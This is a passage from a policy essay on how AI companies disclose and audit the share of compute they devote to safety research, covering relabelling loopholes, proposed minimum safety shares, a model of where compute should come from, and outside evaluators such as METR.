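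Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its method and an estimate of its error rate. It also describes about 30 projects that it doesn't count as capabilities research, chosen at random with a higher chance for those that use more compute. If disguised capabilities work made up 10 per cent of this non-capabilities compute, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including some. If it made up 2 per cent, the chance would be only 45 per cent for one sample, but 91 per cent for four fresh samples over two months. Somebody would still have to recognize the disguised work from the company's own description of it.

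A third-party auditor verifies the results. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors have to check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. The second check matters because even a complete log of nine data centres would not show secret experiments run in a tenth data centre.

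The published figure could include more than safety research. Larsen and Dean's example lab uses 4 per cent of its compute for "non-capabilities R&D", and the definition that Westover and Sheffield propose, for instance, leaves room in that category for narrow product development. Employees who wanted to know the share for safety would need the company to break that category down.

### Relabelling one project

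A single project shows the effect of the labels most clearly. Suppose the example lab's 4 per cent is all safety research, and the lab uses another 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. One project in the capabilities category, which takes 3 per cent of the lab's compute, trains a model to find mistakes in code that other models have written. This helps people supervise AI agents and also helps the lab build a better programming product, so the lab could defend any of three labels for the project.

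| Label for the project | Safety's share of research compute | Safety's share of all compute | Capabilities' share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 5.9% | 4% | 64% |
| Half and half | 8.1% | 5.5% | 62.5% |
| Safety | 10.3% | 7% | 61% |

By relabelling one disputed project as safety research, the lab can raise its reported safety share by three-quarters and meet the hypothetical 8 per cent pledge without reallocating any chips. Capabilities research appears to shrink by less than 5 per cent. A few disputed labels are therefore tolerable to someone who wants to cap capabilities research, but even one may change the answer for someone who wants to know whether safety researchers are getting their chips.

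The top row comes from Larsen and Dean's strict rule. Under that rule, a safety team's official share would fall if its methods turned out to improve the product.

### Loopholes and the 6 per cent error

Larsen and Dean argue that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that had agreed to slow down would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They worry most about two abuses that don't require an outright lie: running capabilities work on someone else's compute, and classifying capabilities work as something else. They propose that companies state explicitly that they do neither. Executives might still deceive the auditor, and staff might hide work from the executives.

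They argue that companies could limit the error to about 6 per cent with additional auditing measures, even under that pressure. The figure is the scheme designers' own estimate rather than a trial result, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

How much an error of 6 per cent matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all the company's compute, auditors could easily tell a lab that uses 64 per cent for capabilities research from one that has cut this to 20 per cent, as Larsen and Dean's second example lab has. But if they measured a safety share of 4 per cent, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent. If the error is instead a percentage of each category's own size, the true safety share would be between about 3.8 and 4.2 per cent, which is more than precise enough. It seems safer to plan for the first meaning,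 because mislabelled work moves from one category to another, and an amount that is trivial in a large category can be bigger than the whole of a small one.

A disclosure scheme that works well for slowing AI down could thus be a poor way to check a promise to a safety team. An auditor could check the promise more simply by confirming the company's total compute and adding up what the team's own jobs used, since the team knows which jobs it ran. The disputed projects elsewhere in the company wouldn't affect the answer. This would have settled how much compute the Superalignment team received, though not whether other teams were doing the same kind of research.

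### Fixed minimum shares

Some researchers want a rule that sets the share, so that safety teams don't depend on a company's promises. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. In Larsen and Dean's first example lab, a third of research compute would be about 23 per cent of all compute. Anthropic's 6 per cent would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third, if we treat a share of money as equivalent to a share of compute.

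AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon after the lab employees' letter of July 2026, makes a far more drastic proposal. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 per cent for capabilities research, so safety would get at least five-sixths of the research compute. The group would start with a safety minimum of around 5 per cent and raise it once the rules had proved workable. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits.

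There is a good case for a common minimum, because a lab that gives up chips on its own may fall behind its rivals, and a rule that binds them all removes much of that disadvantage. The AI Futures Project adds that a percentage is hard to abuse politically. A government that wanted to punish a particular company could try to influence an assessor's judgement of how risky its models were, but it couldn't easily use a percentage that applied equally to every company. Bribery would be easier to catch for the same reason.

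The obvious objection is that companies would relabel their existing work as safety research. The AI Futures Project accepts that a regulator couldn't reliably tell safety research from capabilities research, because most research will probably be a mixture and the company knows much more about it than the regulator does. It therefore proposes that companies be required to publish the results and code from all work done on safety compute, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors.

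A publication requirement would discourage the worst relabelling, but researchers who had to publish their code might avoid experiments on the company's newest models for fear of revealing how those models work. Those experiments are often the most relevant. The proposal lets researchers ask an auditor for permission to withhold more. It also accounts for safety research that advances capabilities. In its forecasts, devoting 25 per cent of compute to safety research helps capabilities as much as devoting an extra 5 per cent to capabilities research would, which doubles the effective capabilities budget.

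Publishing safety research does less to prevent waste. Suppose a lab has to raise its safety share of compute from 5 to 25 per cent before it can hire anyone, so the same researchers have five times as much compute. If their output depends on compute with an exponent of 0.45, which Greenblatt uses for software progress, they get about twice as much done. With an exponent of 0.15, they get only 27 per cent more done. Executives with a quota to fill might also approve enormous, dull experiments, because those are the easiest way to use up compute and the company could still publish the results. A minimum that rose gradually, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would give a lab time to hire people with better ideas.

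The group would prefer limits on the risk that each company creates, estimated by outside assessors, over a constant share, but it regards such limits as harder to run well. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous. A company would have an incentive to move compute and staff towards safety research, or towards wider use of existing models, only when it crossed such a threshold. Companies would not have to fill a quota before then, but the proposal would do nothing for a safety team that was already short of chips.

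### Who should give up the chips

Gan asks whether the compute for a minimum safety share should come from serving customers or from capabilities research. In the model, a lab begins with 50 per cent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. It needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator trying to reduce the danger can take only about two months' worth of service from customers and cannot delay any advance by more than a year.

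Taking computing power for safety from customers leaves them with less now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capabilities research delays the final model by about 0.11 months per percentage point, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. A point taken from capabilities research therefore reduces the danger by about 25 per cent more than one taken from customers. Customers still lose something in this case, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will release when it is finished.

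The answer depends on how many of those chips customers could eventually use. If they could use all of them and end up with 95 per cent of the lab's compute, a delay would deprive them of a lot of service, and taking compute from customers would yield roughly a third more safety than a delay for each unit of service lost. If customers could never use more than their original 45 per cent, a delay would have an advantage of about the same size. The two sources yield equal safety per unit of service lost when customers end up with 63.5 per cent.

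Gan then applies the model to Anthropic's accounts. At least 73 per cent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that was research, the lab does so much research that a small cut would cause little delay, and capabilities research should give up the compute regardless of what customers could use later. This conclusion requires a research share above 64 per cent. But the 73 per cent also includes free users and the staff's own use of the models, so the true share could be below 64 per cent.

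In the model, a safety share lowers the chance of catastrophe more when it is concentrated early. A constant share of 14.8 per cent, taken from customers' service, lowers the chance from 75 to about 58 per cent. If the lab instead gives safety 25.8 per cent early on and then returns to 5 per cent, customers lose the same amount of service and the chance falls to 52 per cent. If that is right, a pledge that a company can fulfil in the pledge's final year is worth much less than one it fulfils evenly.

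The AI Futures Project, by contrast, argues that time is most valuable late in the process, when more capable AI systems can help with the research. Gan assumes that a month of safety research achieves as much at the start as at the end. Late research would deserve the larger share relative to customers only if its productivity rose more than threefold over the 18 months. That may well happen if AI systems take over most of the work, but nobody has a measurement that would settle the question.

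The model has other weaknesses as a basis for setting a quota. It assumes the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and can enforce the split, which is what Larsen and Dean are trying to make possible. The modelled lab has no aims of its own, so it never relabels anything. The 63.5 per cent figure also depends heavily on how quickly extra computing power becomes less useful to customers. One plausible change in that assumption lowers the figure to 43 per cent, and another raises it above 100, where capabilities research should always pay.

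Gan examines what happens if safety research also advances capabilities and the regulator has to fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. Not knowing how productive the research is does little harm, but not knowing whether it also speeds up capabilities can leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. The boundary between the two kinds of research is hard to account for, but on these numbers it is also one of the more valuable things for a regulator to find out.

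### Present rules and outside checks

No rule now in force requires a lab to give safety research a particular share of its compute. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise that their management will oversee the allocation of suitable resources, including computing power, staff, money and access to information, to the people responsible for managing severe risks. But the code doesn't define how much is suitable, and signatories don't have to publish a figure. A safety lead in Europe could cite the code when arguing for compute, though most safety leads elsewhere could not.

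Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that several recent US state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. A company can describe them at length without mentioning compute. Larsen and Dean would first include their proposed disclosures under one of these laws, California's SB 53, and later move them into financial reports, where a false statement is more dangerous for the people who sign it. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

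Independent safety indices, such as the Future of Life Institute's, grade companies mainly on what they publish and on the answers they choose to give. An index's staff could ask about compute but couldn't check the answers. Outsiders can estimate some compute totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). These estimates would help expose a wildly wrong total, but they don't separate safety research from other research.

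The most promising development is that outside evaluators have begun working inside the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

Such evaluators could check compute, among other things. When Anthropic published its 6 per cent figure, it said it planned to have embedded evaluators monitor key metrics like the ones in that post. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead of publishing the evidence, it shows it to evaluators, who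 publish their conclusions. Anthropic had published a compute share itself four weeks earlier, so it evidently considers some compute figures more sensitive than others.

The first results show that much of the evidence from an independent assessment can go unpublished. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

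METR could at least say that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic redacted nothing from a smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although older terms let the company veto the whole review. The reviewers had seen only a report that Anthropic had written. Evaluators with deeper access can report more, including more that a company will want to remove.

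Getting permission to publish takes work even when it is granted. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who had just run a months-long process to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI, criticizes the requirement that evaluators justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. The share of compute that goes to safety should be easier to justify disclosing than most information, since a rival could do very little with it.

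### Whether employees would see the figures

Most of these arrangements direct information to people other than staff. METR interviews employees and reads internal data, but an Anthropic researcher learns METR's conclusions from the same redacted report as everyone else. The EU code makes management responsible for resources but doesn't give safety researchers a right to inspect the budget.

Larsen and Dean's scheme would help employees, though that isn't its main purpose. If a lab published every two weeks the share of compute going to each category, a safety team's lead could compare the team's budget with the total for its category, and a junior researcher could see whether a shortage of chips was lab-wide. However, Lifland considers verification by auditors essential and publication desirable but less necessary. If companies adopted only verification, an auditor and a few executives would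 know the shares, but the safety team would still have to guess.

Publishing the shares might also reveal more than a company likes, since rivals could infer from a sudden rise in the capabilities share that a large training run had begun. The company could deal with that by publishing quarterly averages a few months late. These would be useless for supervising a slowdown but adequate for checking whether the company had kept a promise to its researchers.

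A lab could also show the figures only to its staff. Ai2 already budgets its GPU time openly, and a large lab could tell every team its share, the total used to calculate that share, and the number of requests refused. Leaks are a risk in a company of several thousand people, but the safety teams are much smaller, and their leads could see the figures under the same confidentiality rules that cover unreleased models.

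Employees have some influence over disclosure. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges people at frontier labs to press their leaders to share more information publicly, and points out that OpenAI published the design and training recipe of its GPT-3 model as recently as 2020. Asking for the percentage of compute that goes to safety is modest by comparison. It is also a fairly easy way to test an employer, because a company that won't tell even its own safety researchers their share can't plausibly give competition as the reason.
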